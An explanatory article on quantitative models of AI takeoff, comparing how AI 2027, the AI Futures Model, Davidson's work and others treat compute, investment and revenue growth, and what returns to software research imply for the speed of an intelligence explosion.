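# Investment, revenue and compute growth in models of AI takeoff

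## The feedback loops that can speed up AI progress

AI takeoff is the period between AI that can automate much of AI research and AI that far exceeds human ability. To estimate how long it would last, forecasters build models that start from one milestone, such as AI that can do all of a company's programming, and calculate how soon a later one follows. These models centre on a feedback loop in which AI helps to make better AI. In some, AI keeps improving its own software while the stock of chips stays fixed. In others, AI earns revenue or attracts investment, which pays for more chips, and those chips are used to make better AI.

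*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, a survey from the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, divides forecasters into two rough camps. Those who expect better algorithms to drive progress first tend to predict a burst lasting three to twelve months, with chips and robots taking over later. Those who expect chips and robots to come first tend to predict a build-up over five to twenty years.

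### Compute, software and effective compute

Compute is the computing power available for training AI, running it and testing research ideas. Researchers often count it in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations on a chip. Software progress is anything that gets more capability out of the same compute, such as better training algorithms or better data. Effective compute is compute multiplied by software efficiency.

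Suppose a company trains its models on 10,000 chips. Over a year it buys 10,000 more, doubling its compute, and its researchers find methods that reach the same capability with a third of the compute, tripling its software efficiency. Together, these changes increase its effective compute sixfold, compared with threefold without the new chips.

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, splits the physical side further. Effective compute in the largest training run equals software efficiency, times the FLOP that a dollar buys, times the dollars spent, so its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of the three. This split is useful because the feedback loops act on different terms. Better algorithms raise software efficiency, better chips raise the FLOP per dollar, and richer AI companies spend more.

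*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) uses an estimate that compute was recently growing 4.2-fold a year while algorithms became three times as efficient each year, for combined growth of 12.6-fold. Measured in doublings, compute supplied about 57% of that growth. A model that holds compute constant from the start of takeoff therefore removes more than half of the earlier growth, and software would have to double in efficiency 2.3 times as often to make up the loss.

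The split between software and compute is uncertain, though. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of software progress that range from threefold a year for the main training stage to tenfold for all stages together. At tenfold, software would have contributed more than compute. The paper also cites evidence that new algorithms help more in very large training runs than in small ones. If so, the gains from software and compute do not simply multiply, and some apparent software progress depended on having more chips.

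### What has to happen before each loop closes

The software loop needs no new equipment. AI systems write code, run experiments and find a better training method, the developer uses that method to train a new model, and the new model does the next round of research. Each round has to wait for people or AI to write the new code and for a training run to finish. The main delay is training, which Davidson and colleagues estimate takes about three months for a leading model, though improvements added after training take much less time. Part of this loop is already running. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

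Two more loops go through hardware. In the chip technology loop, AI improves chips by taking over the thinking at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. A better design helps AI only after a factory adopts it and prints enough new chips to add substantially to the existing stock. Printing can start within weeks of a new design, but matching the existing stock would take roughly a year, judging by how fast Nvidia's AI chip sales have doubled. Advances at ASML take longer still, because workers must build and install the new machines.

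In the chip production loop, robots and AI mine the materials for chips, then build and run the factories that make them. The extra chips train better AI, which designs better robots. This loop requires new factories, and a chip factory takes years to build. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first, then chip research, then chip production. AI companies can collect the data they need for software by observing their own programmers, whereas much of the skill of chip-making is passed on through apprenticeship at other firms, and progress in robotics has been slow. They also expect the delays to shrink as AI improves, so today's lags are a better guide to the early pace of the hardware loops than to their later pace.

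In the economic loop, better AI brings in more revenue or raises the output of the whole economy, and some of that money is spent on compute. The compute is used to train better AI and run more copies of it, which brings in more revenue. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), the extra output also pays for more research. The loop depends on customers finding a use for the AI and paying for it, and on compute buyers then obtaining working chips.

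Cunningham and colleagues point out that this loop can be read at two scales. For a single company, output is its own revenue, and a company whose sales grow can buy more chips without moving their price much. They consider it self-evident that this is already happening, and it doesn't require a visible change in GDP. For the world as a whole, output is GDP, and the world can't get more chips by outbidding other buyers. Factories have to make more, so at that scale the economic loop has to wait for the chip industry to expand production.

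According to 80,000 Hours, the compute of the leading AI companies has grown three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold. These figures are consistent with a feedback loop in which revenue pays for more compute, but they do not show that it does. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies' budgets come mostly from investors, who base their funding on what they expect AI to earn. Investment can therefore arrive years before revenue does, and it can also stop before revenue does.

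### The software equation

Most models of the software loop adapt an equation from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 theory of innovation. In that theory, researchers produce new ideas, and old ideas affect how hard new ones are to find. The equation describes a feedback loop when AI replaces the human researchers, because the better algorithms they find allow more of them to run. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu calculate the number of AI researchers by multiplying the quality of the algorithms by the compute available for running AI researchers, then dividing by the compute that one copy needs. If a company can run 100,000 copies and then doubles the efficiency of its software, it can run 200,000 on the same chips.

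Write S for software efficiency and C for compute. Research labour is then proportional to S·C, and

rate of software improvement = S^(1−β) × (S·C)^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more research is done in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make it about 1.5 times as fast, because some duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a given research effort always improves software by the same percentage. The higher β is, the more that percentage shrinks as software gets better.

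To see whether progress speeds up, divide both sides by S. The growth rate of software comes out as S^(λ−β) × C^λ. Hold C fixed and everything depends on the sign of λ−β. Each time S doubles, the larger AI workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ and the harder problems divide it by 2^β. If λ is the larger, the next doubling takes less time than the last one did. The usual way to put this is as a ratio, the return to research:

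r = λ/β

The parameter r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If software research is fully automated and compute is fixed, the growth rate of software efficiency rises when r is above 1, stays constant when r is exactly 1 (steady exponential growth), and falls when r is below 1.

As an invented example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, then r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the tenth takes a little over three, and the infinite series of doublings takes about seven and a half years in total. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. If β is 0.75 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 11% longer than the one before.

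The ratio r determines only whether progress speeds up or slows down. How quickly that happens depends on the gap between λ and β. A λ of 0.3 and a β of 0.25 also give an r of 1.2, but each doubling is then only about 3% shorter than the last. Progress can still be fast for a period when r is below 1, because handing research over to AI can bring a large initial jump in speed, and r only governs what happens after the jump.

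No real system reaches infinity. As the easy gains run out, r falls below 1 and growth slows, but growth can accelerate before that point. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, give the human population as an example, since for most of history more people meant both more farmers and more inventors of farming methods. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million to 400 million, but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion.

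They collect estimates of r for software from several fields: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard kind of optimisation problem), 1.4 for training image classifiers and 3.5 for automated problem solvers. These estimates count only efficiency, meaning the same result for less compute. An estimate by Davidson and Thomas Houlden that also counts new capabilities, and allows for limited compute for experiments, is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The loop would accelerate only if r is above 1, and the range includes values on both sides, so the history of software does not settle whether it would. Davidson and colleagues put the odds at about even, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation.

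The hardware loops look stronger by the same test. Each doubling of all the inputs to chip research has produced about five doublings in FLOP per dollar. Davidson and colleagues cut that to three because AI would replace the thinking but not the laboratory equipment. They double it to six because more compute allows better AI as well as more of it, then reduce it to about four because ideas get harder to find. Several of these steps are guesses, but four is well above 1. For chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so r starts near 1, and any improvement in the robots pushes it higher. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 65% for chip technology alone and 80% for chip production alone, though the loops most likely to accelerate also take the longest to complete.

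One weakness of the equation is that it treats λ as a constant, so enough AI researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. A robot factory's productivity will not double in ten minutes, however many engineers work on it, because they have to find, install and test each improvement before the next round can start. AI research also has steps that must happen in order. In a training run, for example, some calculations must wait for earlier ones. Trammell argues that only so many researchers can usefully work at once, and that better tools raise this limit. If the limit rises as fast as the AI workforce grows, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly, acceleration comes more slowly, and if it rises much more slowly, automation may make growth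 faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody has measured which of these cases holds, so an r above 1 estimated from historical data is weaker evidence for an explosion than it looks.

### Four ways to treat compute

So far C has stood still. Modellers have four ways of handling it.

- Compute stays fixed throughout takeoff. AI 2027, a scenario with supporting forecasts that appeared in April 2025, forecasts takeoff this way.
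- Compute grows on an outside schedule, which the modeller writes down in advance and which AI's earnings cannot change. The AI Futures Model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), does this.
- Compute rises by a spending rule, so that investment goes up as AI advances and the economy grows. Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model has a rule of this kind.
- Investors inside the model choose how much compute to buy from the returns they expect. GATE, an economic model from the research group Epoch AI, works like this.

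The choice matters so much because the equation for software's growth rate contains the factor C^λ, so every doubling of compute speeds up software research, whatever r is. In the slowing case above, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.75, each doubling of software takes longer than the last if compute is fixed. If compute instead doubles once a year on a schedule set outside the model, software growth settles at a steady four doublings a year.

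The threshold for accelerating growth falls if AI progress also increases compute. If every doubling of software brings in enough money to raise compute by about 41%, which is half a doubling, growth accelerates whenever r is above two-thirds. An r of 0.8, which meant a slowdown with fixed chips, would then mean an explosion. But this calculation assumes that the money buys working chips immediately. If data centres take a year or two to start running after they are ordered, a software loop that takes months could be over before the chips arrive.

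### Takeoff in capabilities and takeoff in effects

Models also differ in which kind of takeoff they time. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* define capabilities takeoff speed as how quickly AI improves as it nears and passes human level, and impact takeoff speed as how quickly its effect on the world grows over the same stretch. AI 2027 forecasts capabilities takeoff, from a superhuman coder (AI that does the best engineer's coding work faster and in many copies) to artificial superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task). GATE models AI's effects on the economy. A one-year forecast from AI 2027 and a fifteen-year forecast from GATE would not necessarily contradict each other.

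Davidson's 2023 report measures takeoff speed in years. The count starts when AI could readily automate a fifth of cognitive tasks and stops when it could readily do the rest as well, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that firms would profit from switching and could do it within a year if they made it a priority, whether or not they actually do. Davidson also considered using the number of years GDP growth takes to rise from 5% to 30% a year. That is easy to measure, but bottlenecks elsewhere could hold GDP back even while AI improved explosively.

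The software loop only needs AI to be good at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of skill a narrow capability, and show that narrow capabilities could accelerate while the broad capabilities that most of the economy would pay for do not. The economic loop needs broad capabilities, or investors willing to wait for them. In a 2026 survey they cite of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. The economic loop has therefore barely started at the scale of GDP, even though AI companies' revenue has been multiplying every year.

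## AI 2027's forecast of takeoff with fixed compute

The scenario AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI goes from automating its programming to superintelligence within 2027. The accompanying *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gives a median estimate of about a year from a superhuman coder to artificial superintelligence (ASI). It assumes that OpenBrain's compute for training, experiments and everything else stays at the level it had when it trained the superhuman coder.

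### The case for leaving out chips and money

Kokotajlo and Lifland focus on software because they think it has the strongest feedback loop, since better algorithms come into use almost immediately while better chips take longer. A takeoff of about a year also leaves little time for compute to grow.

They also held compute fixed because they ran short of time to model its growth. They list this omission among the forecast's limitations, and their later model includes compute growth. They think including it would only strengthen the conclusion, because some extra hardware makes a fast takeoff more likely.

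Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario for a general audience, explains the argument more plainly in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten. Sceptics expect a shortage of compute to slow AI research, and regulation and the time needed to build factories to slow AI's spread through the economy, so that takeoff lasts decades. Alexander and his co-authors reject the first obstacle because they think smarter researchers get more out of the same chips. By his account, about half of AI progress since 2020 has come from better algorithms, so if algorithms improve ten times as fast while compute stands still, AI as a whole still improves five times as fast. In their view, factories and regulation start to matter only once there is a superintelligence to deal with them.

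The argument about lack of time is partly circular because it holds only if takeoff is short. This weakens the median forecast only slightly, but it matters a good deal for the slow-takeoff cases.

### Four milestones and the work between them

Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the AI 2027 scenario, and estimate how long it would then take to reach three more milestones.

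- A superhuman coder does the coding part of AI research as well as the company's best engineer and 30 times faster. With 5% of its compute, the company can run 30 of these agents for every human researcher it has.
- A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard in all of AI research, including the choice of experiments.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is far better than the best human. Measured in doublings of skill, its lead over the company's best researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one.
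- ASI has a lead of that kind over the best human professional in every cognitive task.

For each gap, AI 2027 estimates how long people would take to cross it without AI's help, with the same number of researchers and the same chips. It considers four cases for the gap from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher. It gives a 15% chance that the coder is already a superhuman researcher, because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for AI. It gives a 25% chance that the coder only needs new training tasks, which would take human engineers about two years to build. It also gives a 30% chance that the missing skills take much more compute to train than coding did, and another 30% chance that there is a scientific obstacle, such as AI needing too much data to learn research. Solving either problem would take about five years. Combined, the cases give a 15% chance of zero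 years and otherwise a median of four.

Fixed compute directly lengthens one of those cases, the one in which research skills take more compute to train. The company can't add chips to train them sooner, so it has to wait until better algorithms reduce the compute needed.

For the later gaps, AI 2027 uses a rule close to the software equation, in which each doubling of all the research ever done multiplies the value of AI's research work by a fixed amount. It assumes that the field has done ten years' worth of research at its 2025 rate by the time AI matches OpenBrain's median researcher. Another five years of human work would then produce a superhuman AI researcher, raising the total 1.5-fold, from 10 to 15. The gap from there to a superintelligent AI researcher is twice as large in doublings, so the total has to grow 1.5-fold twice more, from 15 to about 34, which would take 19 more years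 of human work.

AI 2027 guesses that ASI lies one and a half times as far again. The total then has to reach about 114, which takes 80 more years if every input has its median value. The simulation, which varies the inputs, gives a median of 95 years.

These inputs are mostly guesses. The forecasters acknowledged in a December 2025 note that the forecast relies substantially on intuition. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland called the human-only years the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them.

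### How much AI speeds up the work

The AI R&D progress multiplier is how many weeks of software research without AI would equal one week with AI, at about the same compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland put it at 5 for the superhuman coder, 25 for the superhuman AI researcher, 250 for the superintelligent AI researcher and 2,000 for ASI.

AI 2027 estimates that a superhuman coder would speed up AI research about 5 times. It expects coding itself to become about 100 times faster, but people would still have to wait for experiments to run and decide what to try next. The gain comes from using the same chips better. A company could put all its compute behind its most important project for a while, since that team would no longer leave chips idle while it wrote code. The forecast estimates that this would speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Running smaller experiments would add a factor of 1.2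 to 2, catching bugs before they ruin a run would add about the same, and testing more things in each experiment would add 1.1 to 1.5. The product is 5.8 after a small deduction because copies of one AI share its blind spots, and the forecast lowers this to 5.

A similar list for the superhuman AI researcher gives a speedup of 417 times, which Kokotajlo and Lifland reject as too high, so they use surveys instead. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that they would work at 60% of their usual speed with a tenth of their compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lower this to 40% for leading AI companies, whose research uses more compute, and extrapolate to 22% with a thirtieth of the compute. Researchers who work 30 times faster have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of their own time, so progress is about 7 times faster (30 × 0.22). They multiply this by 3 for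 having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best, then cut the result by about half for lack of diversity, which gives a speedup of 26 times. A survey of five current and former employees of leading AI companies gives 24 after some adjustment.

AI 2027 bases the increase from 25 to 250 on a survey of eight of its authors' friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They were asked how much faster research would go if all their colleagues were as good as the best one rather than the median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, of which about 3.25 came from research taste, or skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such steps above the best human, which gives a factor of 3.25 squared, or about 10. The last factor of 8, for ASI, is a rougher guess.

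The multipliers therefore already allow for a shortage of experiment compute, though critics think that the shortage would slow research far more than this.

### From human-only years to months

Going from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher takes four human-only years. At a constant multiplier of 5, that would be 0.8 calendar years. But the multiplier climbs towards 25 as the AI improves, so the later part of the work goes faster. If it rises by the same percentage with each equal share of the work, then

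calendar time = human-only years × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln(25/5)

The factor after the multiplication sign is almost exactly 0.1, so each human-only year takes about five weeks and four take 0.4 calendar years. The 15% chance of no gap lowers the median to about 3.4 human-only years, or 0.34 calendar years. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation gives 0.3 calendar years, which moves the date from March to July 2027. The same formula with the other multipliers reproduces their results for the later gaps.

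| Gap | Human-only years (median) | Multiplier | Calendar years (median) | Median date reached (80% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4, with a 15% chance of 0 | 5 to 25 | 0.3 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.3 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to ASI | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) |

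The median lengths of the three gaps add up to about nine months, but the median date for ASI is thirteen months after the start. Each gap has a small chance of being very long, and one long gap is enough to delay ASI, so the median total time is longer than the sum of the medians.

The human-only work grows about fivefold from one gap to the next, and takeoff stays fast only because the multiplier grows at least as quickly. If the multiplier stayed at 25, the 19 years of work would take nine months and the 95 years would take almost four years. The whole takeoff would then last about five years, even though the research would be no harder.

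Four professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch separately estimated how long the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher would take. Their combined median was 0.55 years, almost twice as long as Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate, which puts the superhuman researcher in October 2027. Three of them also forecast the step to a superintelligent AI researcher. Their estimate of the human work needed was lower than Kokotajlo and Lifland's (11.5 years against 19), but their estimate of the calendar time was higher (1 year against 0.3). They therefore seem to have expected a much smaller speed-up from AI, though with only three forecasters the difference could easily be noise.

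### Why the slow cases run past 2100

Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for ASI runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100, so they give at least a 10% chance to a takeoff of more than seventy years. Most of this tail comes from compounding in the rule for diminishing returns. Suppose people need 25 years instead of 5 to get from AI at the level of a median researcher to a superhuman researcher, which is the upper end of Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for that gap. Total research then has to grow 3.5-fold, from 10 years' worth to 35. To cross the next gap, it has to grow 3.5-fold twice more, which takes almost 400 human-only years instead of 19, and reaching ASI takes about 18,000 more.

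Even if the multiplier rises from 250 to 2,000, 18,000 years of work takes about thirty calendar years. If ASI is also twice as far off as AI 2027 guesses, the work grows to almost 800,000 years and takes more than a thousand calendar years. The simulation does not vary the multipliers, so unusually productive AI cannot offset a hard research problem in any of its runs.

Fixed compute helps produce these figures because the simulated OpenBrain can make progress only by finding better algorithms. When algorithms become hard to improve, a real company would train larger models on more chips and run more experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland think their 90th percentile for the final gap is probably too high, but they find it at least conceivable that software progress would slow dramatically before reaching ASI if training compute never grew.

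The assumption of fixed compute is therefore much less realistic in the slow cases than in the fast ones. A company's stock of chips might double or triple in one year, and over thirty years it would certainly grow. The dates after 2100 come from assuming that a company buys no chips for decades.

### The return to research, and a second estimate

The forecast also implies that r, the return to research, is about 4 if total research grows from 10 years' worth to 15 during the step from a median researcher to a superhuman one. That step makes progress about five times as fast, which is 2.3 doublings, while total research grows by a little under 0.6 of a doubling, and r is the first number divided by the second. If Kokotajlo and Lifland had assumed ten years of human work for this step instead of five, r would be 2.3, and the step to a superintelligent AI researcher would take 60 human-only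 years instead of 19.

AI 2027 compares its estimate of r, 4, with Davidson's estimates of 2 in 2022 and 1.2 more recently. The comparison is loose because AI 2027 counts doublings in the value of AI's research work, while Davidson counts doublings in software efficiency. AI 2027 attributes the disagreement to how new abilities should be counted. Davidson starts from gains in efficiency, whereas AI 2027 prefers to consider how much more compute an old algorithm would need to match a new result, which can be an enormous amount. It gives the example of Magnus Carlsen, who could study chess for billions of years and still lose to the best chess programs. Davidson doubles r to allow for new abilities, which AI 2027 considers too small an adjustment. Nobody has a good way to measure the right adjustment, so AI 2027's higher figure again rests on intuition.

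However, a fast software-only takeoff does not depend on an r of 4. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, had already argued from past software progress that AI's contribution to research could outweigh diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, then estimated the size of the effect, using the r of 1.2. Their model starts when AI has fully automated AI research, which is later than the arrival of a superhuman coder. Besides r, it includes the initial speedup from automation, the distance to the limits of software, and how much adding parallel researchers helps.

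Davidson and Houlden estimate a chance of about 60% that software improvements alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year. A year of progress here means the combined progress from compute and software in a year at recent rates. They put the chance of more than ten years' progress in under a year at about 20%. Any growth in compute would add to this progress. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little faith in the exact numbers.

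This estimate is only partly independent of the AI 2027 forecast, since Kokotajlo and Lifland borrowed their treatment of diminishing returns from Davidson's earlier work. But it doesn't use the milestones or the guesses about human-only years, and a large acceleration on existing chips still comes out more likely than not. It gives weaker support for reaching ASI within a year, because three years of ordinary progress might fall well short of ASI.

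### OpenBrain's chips and revenue in the story

In the AI 2027 story, OpenBrain's compute grows throughout takeoff. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projects that the leading AI company's compute will grow 3.4-fold a year, or about 40-fold between March 2025 and December 2027. The world's stock of AI chips would grow 2.25-fold a year, and the company's share of it would rise from about 5% to as much as 20%. The table measures compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

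| Leading company, from Dean's projection | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average compute (H100-equivalents) | 250,000 | 1 million | 4 million | 7 million in the first quarter, 15 million in the last |
| Annual revenue | $4 billion | $14 billion | $45 billion | $140 billion |
| Annual compute cost | $6 billion | $16 billion | $40 billion | $100 billion |

The scenario gives a lower revenue for 2026, $35 billion, which would not quite cover that year's compute. The hardware OpenBrain uses by then is worth $200 billion, and most of it is rented from other companies. Dean expects the leading company to start building its own data centres in late 2026, at a cost of about $90 billion. The compute projection was roughly on track at the end of 2025, when OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier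 labs don't use most AI compute*.

Money matters most before takeoff begins, when it pays for the training runs that lead to the superhuman coder and for the stock of chips that Kokotajlo and Lifland then hold fixed. FutureSearch, which contributed to the scenario, examined whether OpenAI would have enough revenue to afford an intelligence explosion. It concluded that the company could reach $100 billion a year by mid-2027 only if about two-thirds came from AI agents, a business that barely existed at the time of the forecast.

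Once takeoff is under way, OpenBrain puts research ahead of sales. It keeps its best models to itself, and the share of its compute that serves customers falls from 28% in 2026 to 13% at the end of 2027. It shifts compute to experiments, whose share rises from 14% in the first quarter of 2027 to 35% in the last. Because the company's total compute more than doubles over the same period, compute for experiments grows about fivefold. New chips account for only about half of this growth, since a company with a fixed stock of chips could also raise the share for experiments from 14% to 35%. Dean allots only 6% of compute to running the AI researchers because more researchers would be of little use without more compute for their experiments.

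Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey figures give a rough idea of the effect of compute growth, which the forecast leaves out. If a tenth of the compute means 40% of the speed, then doubling compute makes research about a third faster. OpenBrain's new chips would therefore shorten a one-year takeoff somewhat, but they would not turn a slow takeoff into a fast one. The story reaches ASI in December 2027, four months before the forecast's median, because the plot was settled before the forecast was fully adjusted, not because of the extra chips.

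In AI 2027, AI progress has almost no effect on the supply of chips. Dean bases chip production on how fast the industry can expand advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, two steps in making AI chips. AI-designed chips raise average efficiency in 2027 only from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of an H100. In June 2027, algorithms improve ten times as fast as they would without AI, but compute grows at its normal speed, so overall progress is only about five times as fast. By September, OpenBrain has 300,000 AI researchers thinking at 50 times human speed, but a lack of compute for experiments limits the speed-up in algorithmic progress to about 50-fold. The quickest way to get more chips in the scenario is to seize them, and the White House draws up a plan to take over rival companies' data centres, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%.

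The hardware and economic loops become the main drivers of the takeoff in 2028, when superintelligent AI directs the building of robots and factories, and the robots build more of both. Alexander expects investors to fund this willingly, but doubts that the factories could be built as fast as in the scenario.

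## Takeoff when compute grows on an outside schedule

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced the takeoff forecast from the group's earlier *AI 2027* with a model in which the AI company keeps adding chips. It uses one set of equations for the whole period from the present day to ASI. Its inputs include a projection of how much compute and how many human researchers the leading company will have each year. From these it calculates how fast software improves, how much of the research AI takes over, and how much that speeds up the next improvements. Neither AI progress nor AI revenue can change the projection.

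### The schedule and its slowdown

In the projection, compute grows more slowly than the same forecasters assumed for AI 2027. This change and slower hiring are enough to delay the superhuman coder by about a year. Compute growth then slows further as companies reach limits on chip production, investment and energy. Lifland told AXRP that he would forecast significantly earlier dates if compute and staff kept growing at their present pace through the 2030s.

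Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, approximates the schedule in a February 2026 analysis, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year up to 2029, which fits Epoch AI's estimates of recent growth. Yearly growth then falls linearly from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058.

On those figures, compute would roughly double during a one-year takeoff that began in 2032, and grow about 400-fold during a ten-year takeoff that began then. So even on a schedule that slows down, compute growth makes a large difference to a long takeoff, though much less to a short one.

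Even if AI did all of a simulated company's research, the company would still get only the chips set by the schedule. In *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a LessWrong post that builds a variant of the model with compute growing about 180% a year, this assumption seems reasonable over about two years unless the market crashes. It is much harder to defend over ten years. Projected compute growth slows in the 2030s because investors, factories and power supplies have limits, but in a long takeoff AI could already be working on those limits by then.

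The model began using revenue in August 2026, but only to estimate capability, and companies in the simulation don't spend that revenue on chips. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, fitted a curve on which the leading company's annual revenue rises tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI tests. They then guessed how much revenue a company would have when its AI could do all of its coding, and used the curve to convert that revenue into a capability score.

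### The taste-only singularity

The model divides AI research into coding and research taste, meaning skill with experiments. Its first main milestone is an automated coder, which can replace a company's whole coding staff. This is easier to reach than AI 2027's superhuman coder because it requires less speed and fewer copies. The next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, whose taste equals that of the company's best human. After that, people add nothing to the research, and the remaining question is whether AI can keep speeding itself up.

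More coding helps less and less at this stage because the company has limited compute for experiments. Better taste still helps, since it gets more out of each experiment. Software then improves faster, which makes the next AI more capable and gives it better taste. Meanwhile, ideas get harder to find. The forecasters call it a taste-only singularity if improvements in taste are enough to overcome this and make each doubling of the AI R&D progress multiplier take less time than the last, without extra chips or better coding.

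They estimate the outcome from three quantities: how much more the best researchers get from an experiment than the median researcher does, how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the median case the growing difficulty outweighs the improving taste by 0.315 to 0.248, so

length of each doubling ÷ length of the one before = 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2

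Each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last, and there is no taste-only singularity. In AI 2027's forecast, each doubling takes about 30% less time than the last.

This difference compounds quickly. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. At AI 2027's ratio, ten doublings take about 19 months in total. At the new median ratio they take 13 years. (Both figures ignore the limits of intelligence, which would slow the later doublings somewhat, and both hold compute fixed.)

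The simulations vary widely around the median, however. Doublings get faster in 38% of them, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in AI 2027. The AI Futures Project also finds that earlier takeoffs tend to be faster. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% accelerate more sharply than AI 2027 does. This is partly because the forecasters assumed that if coding skill improves quickly, research taste probably does too.

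Most of the disagreement between the two models comes from how fast they assume AI's research taste improves. The forecasters estimated this speed from how quickly AI has moved through the human range on various other measures, for example from mediocre to expert. This method is better than AI 2027's guess, but progress on other tasks may be a poor guide to progress in taste. Lifland told AXRP that the speed of improvement was the most important parameter for judging whether research taste could drive a fast takeoff, and that essentially nobody had studied it publicly.

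### Fewer very slow takeoffs

In the new model, there is a 38% chance that takeoff from a superhuman coder to ASI is as fast as AI 2027's median of about a year. The share of simulations with a taste-only singularity is also 38%, but this is a coincidence. That share comes from a calculation that holds compute and coding constant, whereas the takeoff times include growth in both. A simulation whose doublings would slow on taste alone can still reach ASI quickly because new chips compensate for the slowdown.

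The new model's median takeoff is longer than AI 2027's, but it also gives a lower probability to very slow takeoffs. The forecasters attribute the lower probability to growing compute. In the new model, a company whose software loop fizzles out is no longer limited to the chips it has, and additional chips may eventually get it to ASI.

Very fast takeoffs depend on the software loop instead. The forecasters now consider them less likely, mainly because estimating that loop from research taste gives a less aggressive result than AI 2027's method, which used estimates of how many years the research would take humans alone.

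Two changes moved the median in opposite directions, and the new estimate of the software loop had the larger effect. The slower median is therefore not evidence that compute growth matters little or that it slows takeoff. The forecasters noticed that when doublings speed up or slow down by the same ratio in both models, takeoff is faster in the new one. A brief check suggested that compute growth was the main reason, although the two models also assign different speed-ups to their milestones. A clean test would run the new model with and without its compute schedule, keeping everything else the same.

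### Lifland's adjustment for chips and money

Lifland does not take the model's output as his own forecast. With his parameters, the model gives a 26% chance that ASI arrives within a year of an automated coder and a 43% chance that it arrives within three years. He raises these to 30% and 60%. (The 26% is lower than the 38% above largely because the automated coder is an earlier starting point than the superhuman coder.)

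| Time from automated coder to ASI | Model with Lifland's parameters | Lifland's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| 1 to 3 years | 17% | 30% |
| Over 3 years | 57% | 40% |

His main reason is that the model omits the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy. These have longer lead times than software research, though he thinks even a year might be enough for them to make a substantial difference. They matter most when there is no taste-only singularity, since a company that could not reach ASI on software alone might still get there within three years with more and better chips. Of the 17 percentage points he adds, 13 fall between the first year and the third, as one would expect if the hardware and economic feedback loops start slowly.

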